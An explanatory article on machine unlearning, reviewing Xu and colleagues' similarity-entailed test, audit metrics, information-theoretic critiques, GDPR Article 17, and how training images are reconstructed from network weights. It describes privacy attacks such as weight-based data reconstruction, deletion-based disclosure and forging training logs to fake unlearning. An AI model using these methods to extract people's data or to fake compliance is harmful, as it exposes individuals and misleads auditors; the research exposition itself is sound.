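# Recovering unlearned data through similar training samples: the similarity-entailed test of machine unlearning

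## What unlearning promises, and why similar samples complicate it

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training samples from a model that has already trained on them. Deleting a photograph from a company's servers does not change an image classifier that was trained on it, because the photograph has already affected the classifier's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015. Most early work responded to privacy law, particularly the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, under which people can demand the erasure of their personal data. Researchers have since tried to make language models unlearn copyrighted books and dangerous knowledge.

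Training sets often contain samples that closely resemble one another, and a request to delete one leaves the others in place. In *Forgetting Similar Samples* (January 2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues proposed an experiment to test the effect of this. The experimenter adds close variants of one sample to the training data, unlearns only that sample, and then tries to recover it from the model. They call such a training set a similarity-entailed dataset, which gives the similarity-entailed test its name.

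### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained model

An unlearning request splits the training set D into the forget set F, which contains the samples to be removed, and the retain set D∖F, which contains the rest. An unlearning procedure turns the original model, which was trained on all of D, into the unlearned model. Researchers then compare the unlearned model with a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. This retrained model is the usual reference for correct unlearning because F was not used in its training.

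The comparison has to allow for chance. Starting weights and the order of the samples vary from one training run to the next, so retraining twice on the same data gives two slightly different models. Formal definitions therefore compare probability distributions over models. In the version that Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, take over from earlier work, an unlearning procedure succeeds if, for every set R of possible models,

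Pr[retrained model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model is in R] + δ,

and the same inequality holds with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the distributions coincide, and no examination of the weights could tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. Larger values tolerate some difference.

This definition doesn't require the model to do badly on the forgotten samples. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) took 40,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, put a random 5,000 of them into the forget set, and trained a fresh model on the other 35,000. It correctly classified 86.32% of the forgotten images and 85.91% of the test images, which were never used for training. The retrained model had not seen the forgotten images either, but it classified most of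 them correctly because it had learned what cats and lorries look like from other examples. An unlearning method that reduced accuracy on the forgotten images to zero would therefore have gone too far.

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how to verify unlearning, sorts unlearning methods into exact and approximate. The simplest exact method is retraining from scratch, but this takes too much computation for large models or frequent deletion requests. Another exact method reduces the computation by dividing the training data into shards, training a separate sub-model on each, and retraining only the sub-model whose shard contained the deleted sample.

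Approximate unlearning starts from the existing model and changes it until it behaves more or less as if retrained. Several families of method matter for the experiments on similar samples:

- Relabelling attaches wrong labels to the forget samples and trains the model a little further on them, which breaks the link between each sample and its correct answer.
- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, moving the weights in the direction that raises the model's error on the forget samples.
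- Negative preference optimisation, a method for language models, treats the forget samples as rejected answers and lowers their probability while holding the model near its original behaviour.
- Random-answer fine-tuning trains a language model to give random answers to the questions in the forget set.
- Task vectors are differences between two sets of weights. The developer works out how learning the forget samples shifts the weights, and subtracts that shift.

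Developers often combine one of these with a second training objective on the retain set so that the model keeps its general ability.

### One photograph and its five copies

Suppose a woman asks a company to remove her portrait from the training set of its image classifier. The training set also contains five slightly altered copies: one brighter, one cropped, and three with small patches blacked out. Her request does not list them, so they stay in the retain set. The company then takes the most thorough approach it can, discarding the old model and training a new one without the portrait.

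By the definition above, the company has unlearned the portrait perfectly. But the new model was trained on five pictures of the same face in the same pose, and someone able to extract training images from its weights might recover an image very similar to the portrait.

In the test's terms, the portrait is the target sample and the five copies are its similar samples, or neighbours. Xu and colleagues ask whether unlearning the target also removes its neighbours and, if the neighbours stay, whether they keep the target recoverable.

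For retraining, the answer to the first question is almost certain, since the new model trains on the neighbours. Whether they should be removed is also debatable. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues count any loss of accuracy on similar retained images as collateral damage, and designed their method to prevent it. The question about recovering the target is more troubling for the woman in the example, because her portrait is what she asked the company to remove.

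To isolate the effect of the neighbours, Xu and colleagues ran the experiment both with and without them in the training data. They built their own datasets, although existing ones also contain neighbours. When they clustered 10,000 entries from PKU-Alignment, a public collection of questions and answers for AI safety research, they found many that resembled one another. But such collections don't record which entries are variants of others, and some entries have many more neighbours than others do. In their own datasets, they added five altered images for each target image and fifty paraphrases for each target question and answer.

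### Ways of checking that a model has forgotten

An auditor can check whether unlearning worked in several ways, which sometimes give conflicting results. Xue and colleagues cite a study by Jeon and colleagues in which a model could pass one criterion for successful unlearning and fail another.

Accuracy on the forget set is the easiest thing to measure, but it is a poor guide to whether unlearning worked. As the CIFAR-10 figures show, a model can classify a picture correctly without having trained on it. A drop in accuracy is informative only when compared with the accuracy of a retrained model, and approximate unlearning is supposed to avoid retraining.

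A membership inference attack uses a model's response to a sample to guess whether the sample was in the training data. If the attack indicates that a deleted sample was not in the data, the auditor counts it as forgotten. Xu, Zhu and Zhou (2024), in *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning*, describe the performance of these attacks as unstable. Many of the attacks also require the auditor to train a set of imitation models first, and most people who want their data deleted lack the resources to do that.

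Planted triggers are adapted from backdoors, a form of sabotage. Before training, the data owner adds a small pattern to some samples and gives them a chosen label, so that the trained model assigns that label whenever the pattern appears. If the model has really unlearned those samples, the pattern should no longer produce that label. The check takes little compute and needs only the model's outputs, but it covers only samples prepared beforehand, and later fine-tuning or pruning can make it unreliable. The planted samples may also harm the model.

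A reconstruction test is an attempt to recover the deleted sample. In the method Xu and colleagues developed in 2024, the auditor adjusts candidate images until they fit the mathematical conditions that training samples impose on a network's weights, then looks for the deleted sample among the results. Nobody has to alter the data before training. But the auditor needs the weights, which few companies share, so Xu and colleagues assign the audit to a trusted third party.

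Answer overlap is the counterpart for language models. The auditor asks the question from a deleted question-and-answer pair, before and after unlearning, and measures how many words the model's answer shares with the deleted answer.

For the similarity-entailed test, Xu and colleagues chose reconstruction for images and answer overlap for text because both can detect partial recovery of a sample. Membership inference and planted triggers mostly detect whether a whole sample is present or absent. In the portrait example, the auditor might recover the face clearly but the background only as a blur, which a yes-or-no verdict would not show.

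The finer measurement scores resemblance but can't show where the resemblance came from. A recovered face looks the same whether the model learned it from the portrait or from a brightened copy. Membership inference has its faults, but it is at least meant to test whether a particular sample was in the training data.

### Scoring a partial match

For images the test uses the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which engineers developed to judge the quality of compressed pictures and video. The calculation, as Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity*, set it out, slides a small window, commonly 11 by 11 pixels, over both images at once. At each position it takes the mean brightness of each image within the window (μ₁ and μ₂), the variance of each (σ₁² and σ₂²) and the covariance between them (σ₁₂), and combines them into a local score:

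Q = [(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) × (2σ₁₂ + C₂)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁) × (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)]

The factors with μ compare brightness, and those with σ compare contrast and pattern together. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the fraction stable in dark or flat regions. For 8-bit images, with brightness from 0 to 255, C₁ is usually (0.01 × 255)² ≈ 6.5 and C₂ is usually (0.03 × 255)² ≈ 58.5. The SSIM of the two images is the average of Q over all positions. It is at most 1, and equals 1 only when the images are identical.

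If a copy has the same average brightness as the original and exactly half its contrast, then σ₂ = σ₁/2 and σ₁₂ = σ₁²/2. The brightness part equals 1, and, leaving out the small constants, Q is 1/(1 + ¼) = 0.8. If a copy is perfect except for a black square that fills one window position in ten and leaves the others untouched, the average is about 0.9, because the black positions score almost 0 and the others score 1. A damaged copy can therefore still score high, which is what an auditor looking for partial recovery wants.

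Comparing SSIM values across papers takes some care, because software packages differ in the shape of the window, how they treat the borders and whether they shrink the image first. Venkataramanan and colleagues call the resulting inconsistent measure a "bendable ruler".

For text, the test uses ROUGE, a family of scores first developed to compare automatic summaries with human ones. If a deleted sample consists of a question and an answer, the auditor asks the model the question and uses ROUGE to compare its reply with the deleted answer. Suppose the deleted answer is "the ferry leaves the north pier at noon" and the model replies "the ferry leaves at noon from the pier". Each sentence has eight words. Seven of the words in the deleted answer appear in the reply (only "north" is missing), so the single-word score, ROUGE-1, is 7/8, or 0.875. ROUGE-L also accounts for word order by using the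 longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both sentences, with gaps allowed. Here, that sequence is "the ferry leaves at noon", which has five words, so the score is 5/8, or 0.625.

ROUGE counts shared words and ignores meaning, so it can give a correct answer a low score and a wrong answer a high one. The reply "boats sail at midday from the northern jetty" conveys everything in the deleted answer but shares only "at" and "the" with it, so its ROUGE-1 is 0.25. "The ferry leaves the north pier at dawn" gets the time wrong and scores 0.875. A low score after unlearning is weak evidence that the information is gone, and a high score can partly reflect stock phrasing.

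### What Xu and colleagues found

When the training data included samples similar to the target, Xu and colleagues could reconstruct images very like the target even from models they had retrained from scratch without it. When there were no similar samples, removing the target made the SSIM fall sharply. In almost every comparison, language models' replies to the target's question also overlapped more with the deleted answer if paraphrases had been in the training data. Xu and colleagues conclude that the target's influence survived unlearning. But on the standard definition of unlearning, which Triantafillou and colleagues would rename "untraining", a model that never trained on the target has no influence of it to remove, so whatever an auditor recovers comes from the similar samples.

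## What it means to remove a sample's influence: the theoretical arguments

The definition of "influence" determines whether a retrained model can still contain the influence of a sample it never trained on. Xu and colleagues base their answer on four definitions and one theorem.

Definition 1, taken from Cao and Yang, requires unlearning to produce a model that behaves as if the forget set had never influenced it. Definition 2 describes the influence of a sample x on a model M, written Inf(x; M), as how much x affects the model's weights or outputs, but it gives no formula. Definition 3 covers similar samples but sets no threshold for similarity, and a footnote leaves the decision to a clustering algorithm. Definition 4 covers the similarity-entailed dataset.

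Definition 2 can refer to either counterfactual influence, which is the difference x makes to the model compared with training without x, or recoverable information, which is whatever someone with access to the model could find out about x, regardless of which training data it came from. Definition 1 is most naturally about counterfactual influence, but the proof of the theorem uses a measure of recoverable information.

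### Theorem 1 and its proof

Write T for the target sample, N for one of its neighbours and M for the model. Theorem 1 states that

Inf(N; M | T) < Inf(N; M).

A neighbour adds less influence once the target is known. This is plausible, since a model learns little from a sixth copy of a photograph that it did not learn from the first five. Xu and colleagues conclude that similar samples share influence, and that deleting one leaves the shared influence in the model.

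Their proof replaces influence with mutual information. I(N; M) is the average number of bits by which seeing the model reduces an observer's uncertainty about the neighbour, and I(N; M | T) is the same quantity for an observer who already knows the target. The proof has three steps:

1. Define Inf(N; M) as I(N; M).
2. Split this into I(N; M) = I(N; M | T) + I(N; T; M), where the last term is the interaction information of all three variables.
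3. Since N and T are similar, take I(N; T; M) to be greater than zero. The theorem follows by subtraction.

Step 2 holds for any three variables because interaction information is defined as the difference between the other two terms. Step 3 therefore restates the theorem in different notation. Xu and colleagues support it only by remarking that similar samples share a non-negligible amount of information, but interaction information, unlike ordinary mutual information, can be negative.

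The standard counterexample uses the exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Let the target T and the neighbour N be independent fair coin flips, and let the model M store only their XOR. An observer who sees only M learns nothing about N, because 0 and 1 remain equally likely whichever bit M holds, so I(N; M) = 0. An observer who also knows T can work out N exactly, so I(N; M | T) = 1. Knowing the target raises the neighbour's influence from 0 bits to 1, so the interaction information is −1.

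The inequality also fails when the samples are similar, unlike the independent coin flips. Let N equal T nine times out of ten, and let the model again store their XOR. The stored bit shows whether N and T match but not the value of either, so I(N; M) is still 0. Someone who knows T can use the stored bit to determine N, which removes the remaining uncertainty of about 0.47 bits. The interaction information is therefore about −0.47 bits.

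An image classifier is unlikely to store the XOR of two photographs, and the inequality holds in simpler cases. If the model stores N itself, for example, I(N; M) is 1 bit and I(N; M | T) is about 0.47 bits. Theorem 1 may well describe most real networks, but that would be an empirical regularity, which Xu and colleagues could have measured. Their proof doesn't establish the theorem for similar samples in general.

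The proof also omits a probability distribution that it needs. Mutual information is defined for random quantities, but a particular photograph has fixed pixels. To calculate its mutual information with a model, one has to specify which photographs might have been in its place and how likely each was. Xu and colleagues also explain "given T" as meaning that T was already included in training, whereas in the formula it means that the observer knows T. The two meanings differ for a model retrained without the target, since an auditor can know a sample that the model never trained on.

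### A worked example

Xu and colleagues then argue that an unlearned model "still indirectly depends" on the target through the neighbours. An example with single bits shows the sense in which this is true.

Let the target T be a fair random bit, and let its neighbour N be a copy with a 10% error rate. The training set contains both. A company deletes T and retrains from scratch, and the new model, M′, stores only N.

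T's counterfactual influence on M′ is zero, so an unlearning procedure has nothing left to remove. With N held fixed, the company would have obtained the same model whether T was 0 or 1, or if it had never collected T.

Yet anyone who reads the stored bit and guesses that T has the same value will be right 90% of the time, compared with 50% for a blind guess. In bits,

I(T; M′) = 1 − h(0.1), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

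Since h(0.1) = 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152 ≈ 0.47, the model contains about 0.53 bits of information about a sample that had no effect on it.

More neighbours make the recovery more accurate. Suppose the retain set holds five copies, each with an independent 10% error rate, and the model stores all five. A majority vote then recovers T correctly 99.1% of the time, and the information about T rises to about 0.96 bits, while the counterfactual influence is still zero.

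So "indirectly depends" is correct in the sense that the model and the target are correlated, but the deleted sample no longer influences the model.

### An upper limit on what retraining can reveal

A general result shows that the half bit in the example could only have come from the retain set, K. Retraining computes M′ from K and some randomness, such as the starting weights and the order of the samples. We assume that this randomness is independent of all the data, including T.

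The information that K and M′ together carry about T can be expanded in two ways:

I(T; K) + I(T; M′ | K) = I(T; M′) + I(T; K | M′).

Once K is known, only the training randomness is still uncertain in M′, and that has no connection with T. So I(T; M′ | K) = 0. The last term on the right can't be negative. Therefore

I(T; M′) ≤ I(T; K).

This is the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. Processing data cannot add information about something else, so a retrained model reveals no more about the target than the retain set does. In the worked example, the model reveals exactly as much as the retain set because it stores the whole set. Real training discards much of the information in the retain set, so the model usually reveals less.

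The same structure also supports Theorem 1 in one setting. For a retrained model, a similar expansion gives I(K; M′) − I(K; M′ | T) = I(T; M′). The inequality that Xu and colleagues wanted, applied to the retain set as a whole, therefore holds exactly when the model reveals something about the target. It is not an independent reason to expect recovery, since here it means that recovery is possible.

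The independence assumption can fail in practice. An engineer may reuse a learning rate or stopping point that was chosen by watching a model trained on T, or "retraining" may start from a pretrained network whose training data included the target. In either case, information can reach M′ other than through the retain set, and the bound no longer applies.

Where the assumption holds, a successful reconstruction from a retrained model reflects what the neighbours contain. A reconstruction from an approximately unlearned model may also reflect the target itself, because approximate unlearning starts from weights trained on data that included the target. If an auditor can recover more from the unlearned model than from a model retrained on the same retain set, the difference is evidence that some of the target's own influence survived. Neighbours make this difference harder to detect because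 they raise the retrained model's score, which leaves less room for the unlearned model to exceed it.

### The case for retraining as the standard

Supporters of retraining can argue that a company that deletes a sample should end up with the model it would have had without that sample. Removing more than that damages what the model properly learned from other data.

An experiment by Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, illustrates the damage. They fine-tuned visual question-answering models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 of which formed the forget set, and fine-tuned other copies on only the remaining 900. On one set of questions, a model fine-tuned on all 1,000 answered 99% of the forget questions correctly, and the copy that had never trained on them answered 81% correctly. Across the five main settings, the retain-only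 models scored between 77% and 82% on the forget questions, because some answers can be inferred from the retained data.

Khan and colleagues then unlearned the forget set in 234 models, using six methods at three learning rates. The most aggressive updates lowered accuracy on the forget questions far below the level reached by retraining, but accuracy on the retained questions also fell, dropping below 70% in 64 of the 234 models.

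The worked example shows why such damage can be unavoidable. Suppose the company wants a model, computed from N alone, that carries no information about T. Let a be the probability of some output when N = 0, and b its probability when N = 1. The output must be equally likely whether T is 0 or 1, so

0.9a + 0.1b = 0.1a + 0.9b,

which gives 0.8(a − b) = 0, and hence a = b. The model's output can't depend on N at all. To hide the target completely, the company has to discard everything it learned from the neighbour. Photographs are richer than bits, and a model might lose a face while keeping the background, but the conflict remains for whatever features the target and neighbour share. If the neighbour is somebody else's contribution, that person has lost it to a request they did not make.

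An auditor can also detect incomplete unlearning by comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one. In another experiment, Khan and colleagues trained models on several orderings of the answer options, so that the models would learn the content of an answer as well as its position. They then looked at the forgotten science questions that the models now got wrong in the original order. Unlearned models answered 25% of these correctly in every other ordering, compared with 6% for the retrained model. Knowledge from the retained questions can't explain the difference, because both kinds of model were trained on them.

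### The case for removing everything recoverable

The woman who asked for her portrait to be removed probably cares little which file a reconstruction came from. If a stranger can extract her face from the model, she has suffered the harm she wanted to prevent. On this view, unlearning should be judged by what people can extract from the model, and retraining is one of several ways to limit that.

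Supporters can also question which counterfactual the retraining standard uses. In the similarity-entailed test, Xu and colleagues made the neighbours by altering the target, so without the portrait there would have been no cropped or brightened copies of it. Retraining on the copies produces the model that would have existed if the company had lost one file before training, rather than the model that would have existed if nobody had taken the photograph. "As if it had never been influenced" could refer to either model. There is some case for the second reading when the neighbours are edited copies, but none when a neighbour arose independently, such as a picture of someone who happens to look like the woman in the portrait.

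Auditors also seldom have a retrained model to compare with. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) therefore proposes a criterion called marginal unlearning, which replaces the comparison with a statistical test of independence. The paper also proves that a model that meets this criterion and stays useful satisfies an approximate version of the retraining definition. The two standards can thus be compatible, although in the two-bit example no useful model is completely independent of the target.

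Khan and colleagues measure success by distance from a retrained model, but they concede that a model trained only on the retain set "is not a gold-standard oracle", because the retained data may contain information correlated with the forget set, the reference depends on one particular training recipe, and other equally valid retain-only models may exist. Xu and colleagues describe retraining as widely regarded as a gold-standard baseline, and their test exploits the correlation between the retained data and the forget set.

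Khan and colleagues removed duplicates before testing any unlearning method, whereas Xu and colleagues added them on purpose. One of Khan and colleagues' collections, MMBench, had 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, because each question appeared with its answer options in several orders. A random split left a duplicate of about half the forget questions in the retain set. Khan and colleagues argued that a model trained on the questions it is supposed to forget yields a meaningless score. Removing duplicates is better for ranking unlearning methods, since no method should lose marks for retaining information it was told to keep. But real collections contain duplicates, and a test on cleaned data won't show how much those duplicates expose.

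### Why the weights alone cannot settle the matter

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training with and without a sample can lead to the same weights. An auditor therefore can't, in general, avoid the dispute by inspecting the weights for traces of the target itself.

They compare a model to a Lego castle built with bricks borrowed from friends. Two friends lend identical bricks, the builder uses only one, and its owner asks for it back. The builder could return the unused brick and leave the castle alone. Similarly, a developer who has two identical samples and must unlearn one could leave the model unchanged and truthfully say that training with the other sample would have produced the same model.

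The argument extends to samples that are merely similar. A network trains in small steps, each adjusting the weights using a batch of samples. If moving a sample changes the step by at most L times the distance moved, then replacing the sample with a neighbour within a distance of ε/L changes the step by at most ε. Even without close neighbours, a substitute often exists, because a step depends on the average over the batch, and different batches can have almost the same average.

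Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They took recorded training steps whose batches included a chosen sample. For each step, they drew many random batches from the other data and kept the one that most closely reproduced it. With batches of 1,000 samples, the resulting weights were a distance of about 10⁻⁶ from the recorded ones. When they drew substitutes from only 1,000 samples, a sixtieth of the data, the distance stayed below 10⁻⁴. A developer could use such substitutes to write a plausible training log that omits the deleted sample, without retraining anything, which Thudi and colleagues call forging.

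Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure. The developer has to provide evidence of having run a suitable algorithm, and an outsider has to check it. Their experiments were preliminary, and a stricter check of the log might catch this particular forgery. The formal definition of unlearning also compares whole distributions of models, so two matching sets of weights do not refute it. Thudi and colleagues answer that a developer who controls how batches are drawn could match the distributions too.

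In the similarity-entailed test, recovering a picture of the target from the weights doesn't prove that the target was in the training data, since its neighbours could have led to nearly the same weights. Nor does a failure to recover anything prove that the developer removed the target.

### Retraining and privacy

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that even perfect retraining can expose people, including those who never asked for deletion. Supporters of retraining sometimes treat it as a privacy guarantee, and critics fault it for not being one.

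Deleting a person's data can reveal it, which is a well-known problem. If an organisation publishes the exact sum of its members' salaries before and after Alice withdraws hers, subtraction gives Alice's salary. The data-processing bound doesn't prevent this, because it covers only the retrained model, and the observer also has the old output. Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme case in which an algorithm first publishes a string of random bits z, then, when asked to delete a record x, publishes the XOR of z and x. Each string alone is random noise, so a reconstruction test run only on the final model would find nothing, but the two strings together reveal x completely.

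A less familiar risk is that deleting one person's data can expose someone else's. Suppose five colleagues earn 30, 38, 44, 52 and 61 thousand euros, and their employer publishes the median, 44. Alice, who earns 52, has her entry deleted. Cohen and colleagues define the median of an even number of entries as the lower of the two middle values, so the employer now publishes 38, and Alice learns a colleague's salary because she deleted her own.

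An exact median reveals somebody's value even before any deletion, so Cohen and colleagues also construct a task that is safe until data is deleted. An algorithm can solve this task once with differential privacy, meaning that adding or removing any one person barely changes the distribution of its results. The dataset holds people's records and some marker entries that belong to an attacker. The number of markers determines which batch of counting questions the algorithm must answer about the records, and approximate answers to one batch reveal little. But each time the attacker deletes a marker, faithful retraining has to answer another batch, and eventually the attacker can combine the answers to reconstruct almost every record. The number of markers needed can grow arbitrarily slowly with the size of the dataset.

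The task is artificial, and Cohen and colleagues propose an additional requirement rather than concluding that existing unlearning algorithms are bad. Under this requirement, what the algorithm publishes after deletions should reveal nothing about the remaining people beyond what the first output and the deleted values already revealed. Publishing an exact sum meets the requirement, but publishing an exact median does not. The requirement deliberately leaves out the risk to the deleted person, so it would not protect a target from recovery through its neighbours. It does weaken the idea that a result is private if it matches retraining. Matching retraining concerns which data produced a model, so disclosure has to be checked separately.

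### What the GDPR requires

Xu and colleagues also appeal to the law. They write that the GDPR and its Californian counterpart, the CCPA, "require the complete removal of specific data influences", so that leaving the influence of similar samples in a model undermines both. If so, the law would have settled the choice of standard. (Their reference list names California's legislature as the author of the GDPR and the European Union as the author of the CCPA.)

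Article 17 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people a narrower right, to the erasure of "personal data concerning him or her". It does not mention trained models or use the words "complete" or "influence". The right applies only on certain grounds, such as when someone withdraws consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data, or when the use was unlawful from the start. It has exceptions for freedom of expression, public health, legal claims and some research.

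Article 17 may still apply to a model's weights. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where Europe's privacy regulators coordinate their work, stated in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reproduce it. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data about the people whose data trained it is insignificant, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

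This test resembles the recoverable-information standard, since both depend on what someone can extract. But it requires only an insignificant likelihood of extraction, which is a weaker demand than complete removal, and it concerns people whose data trained the model. It is also a test of anonymity, and the opinion doesn't specify what a company must do to a model after an ordinary erasure request. For models developed with unlawfully processed data, the law firm CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* (2024) reports that regulators might order a company to erase part or all of a dataset or retrain the model.

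For similar samples, the decisive point in Article 17 is whom the data concern. The five altered portraits in the earlier example all show the woman who made the request. If she is identifiable in them, they are personal data concerning her just as the original is, and a request to erase her data covers them on the same grounds, whether or not she listed the files. A company that retrains on the copies has carried out the unlearning correctly on a forget set that was too small. Xu and colleagues are right that such a result would fail her, but the remedy is to find the copies. (Article 17 does mention any "copy or replication", but in a paragraph about data that an organisation has made public, which requires it to take reasonable steps to inform others who are using them.)

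Article 17 gives the woman no right to have a photograph of her twin sister erased, because the photograph concerns the sister. Yet it may look more like the woman's portrait than a heavily cropped copy does, and an auditor might reconstruct a closer match from it. Visual similarity is therefore a poor guide to what the law covers. A newspaper paragraph that names the woman can be her personal data even though it looks nothing like her portrait and someone else wrote it.

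Other cases fall in between, where a model trained only on other people's data produces a statement about her. The EDPB counts inaccurate, statistically inferred details among the personal data that someone might extract from a model, so other people's records could in principle lead to a disclosure about her. But its test for anonymity refers to the people whose data trained the model, which leaves unclear how to treat someone whose own data have all been removed.

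The right to erasure in Article 17 doesn't cover most of the material in the similarity-entailed test. The questions and answers deal with subjects such as sabotaging a car's brakes, and neither they nor their paraphrases concern an identifiable person. A developer may still have excellent reasons to remove every version of such an answer.

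## How training images are recovered from a network's weights

For images, the similarity-entailed test relies on a search that starts from a trained network's weights and produces pictures resembling its training images. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) introduced this search and recovered particular training images by using an equation that links a network's final weights to its training data. An older technique, model inversion, looks for an input that the network assigns to a class with high confidence, and usually yields a blurry picture of a typical class member.

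### Weights as a weighted sum

Suppose a network sorts images into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Given an image x, it computes a number Φ(θ; x), where θ stands for all its weights. The sign gives the predicted class, and a number further from zero means a more confident prediction.

The equation holds for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. Many networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged, are homogeneous. Such a network must not have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer, and only its first layer may add constants (biases) to the inputs of its units.

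Once such a network classifies every training image correctly, training can still lower its error by making the weights larger. The weights keep growing, but their proportions settle. Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved where they settle, assuming the standard logistic error measure and infinitely small training steps. Apart from their overall scale, the weights approach a stationary point of this problem:

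minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training image xᵢ with label yᵢ.

The best solution has the smallest weights that classify every image correctly with an output at least 1 away from zero. Mathematicians call it a maximum-margin solution because, for weights of a given size, it makes the least confident prediction as confident as possible. A stationary point need not be the best solution, but it satisfies the same first-order conditions, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. The search depends mainly on one of them, the stationarity equation:

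θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇θΦ(θ; xᵢ).

The gradient ∇θΦ(θ; xᵢ) lists how much the output for image xᵢ would change if each weight rose slightly. The multipliers λᵢ are zero or positive. The final weights are therefore a weighted sum with one term for each training image.

Another KKT condition allows a positive multiplier only for images on the margin, where yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) is exactly 1, so every other image drops out of the sum. For example, suppose a classifier for two-pixel images outputs w₁ times the first pixel plus w₂ times the second, so that its gradient with respect to the weights is the image itself. The training set contains (2, 0) and (5, 0), both labelled +1, and (0, 2), labelled −1. The smallest weights that meet the constraints are (½, −½), which give outputs of 1, 2.5 and −1. These weights equal ¼ × (2, 0) − ¼ × (0, 2). The image (5, 0) does not appear in the sum, and retraining without it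 would give the same weights, so nobody could recover it from them.

### Solving the equation backwards

An auditor who has the weights can look for images that satisfy the stationarity equation. Haim and colleagues filled m candidate images with random noise, labelled half of them +1 and half −1, and gave each a random multiplier. A program then adjusted the candidates and the multipliers, step by step, to reduce the reconstruction loss:

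L = α₁‖θ − Σⱼ λⱼ yⱼ ∇θΦ(θ; xⱼ)‖² + α₂ Σⱼ max(−λⱼ, 0) + α₃ L_prior.

The first term measures the gap between the actual weights and the weighted sum. The second penalises negative multipliers, so a multiplier of 0.3 adds nothing, while −0.3 adds 0.3 times α₂. The third, L_prior, can include any prior knowledge the auditor has about the data, but Haim and colleagues used it only to penalise pixel values outside the permitted range. The loss has no term for whether candidates lie on the margin, because the scale of the weights when training stops is arbitrary and the auditor can't tell which output corresponds to 1.

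The auditor needs only an upper limit on the number of training images, n. Haim and colleagues set the number of candidate images, m, to 2n, which gives enough candidates of each label however the training images were split between labels. Extra candidates can take a multiplier of zero or duplicate another candidate.

They expected the weights to hold enough information because the stationarity equation is really one equation per weight, which gave more equations than unknown pixel values. Their network for colour images had about 4.1 million weights, whereas 500 images of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours contain about 1.5 million values. This count is only suggestive, because some of the equations may follow from others.

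In a first trial, Haim and colleagues trained a network on 20 points around a circle, with alternating labels. Starting from 100 random candidates, the search found all 20 points, with slight errors. They then trained one network to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection as odd or even, and another to classify CIFAR-10 pictures as animals or vehicles, using 500 images for each. Each network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and unusually small starting weights in its first layer, and was trained for a million passes through the data. The digit network classified 88.0% of new images correctly, and the CIFAR-10 network 77.6%.

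Haim and colleagues ran the search 100 times with different settings, producing 1,000 candidates each time. Many candidates remained noise, but the searches recovered dozens of recognisable, slightly grainy training images. The good reconstructions were of images on the margin, as the theory predicts. Recovery was harder with larger training sets and with ordinary starting weights.

### Extending the search

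Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, adapted the search to networks with more than two classes by replacing the single output with the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. More classes made the training images easier to recover. They obtained 101 good reconstructions from a network trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images in ten classes, compared with 40 from a two-class network trained on the same number of images.

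Buzaglo and colleagues also showed that weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, can make a network more vulnerable. When training with weight decay converges, the gradient of the training loss exactly balances the gradient of the penalty. This makes the weights a weighted sum of gradients, so the search no longer depends on the maximum-margin theorem or small starting weights. With weight decay, they recovered images from a small convolutional network, a type on which the 2022 search had failed. Their largest network was trained on 5,000 images, and they recovered a few dozen of these well.

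Buzaglo and colleagues counted a reconstruction as good if its SSIM with the nearest training image was at least 0.4. They chose this threshold by looking at the pictures, and they describe it as a rule of thumb. Almost every pair above 0.4 looked alike to a person, but so did some pairs below it. The threshold suits their scoring procedure and images of at most 32 by 32 pixels, and there is no reason to expect it to work elsewhere.

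### UnlearnGuard

UnlearnGuard, the reconstruction audit that Xu and colleagues proposed in 2024, is based on this search. The auditor runs it once before the company unlearns a sample and once afterwards.

The search has two stages:

1. Starting from random candidates, the program reduces the stationarity gap and the multiplier penalty, much as in the original method.
2. It continues from those results with an added "prior loss", −|Φ_y(x)|, where Φ_y(x) is the network's score for the class assigned to candidate x. Lowering this loss usually makes the network more confident about the candidate. After each step, the program moves any pixel that has drifted more than ε from its first-stage value back within that limit.

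Xu and colleagues added the second stage to verify more samples than the few on the margin. On 500 MNIST digits, the full search recovered about 255 with an SSIM above 0.15, a much looser standard than 0.4. They judged that a picture at that level still showed part of the original. They say UnlearnGuard supports over 40 times as many verifications as planted triggers do, but their figures, 255 and 10, give a ratio of about 25.

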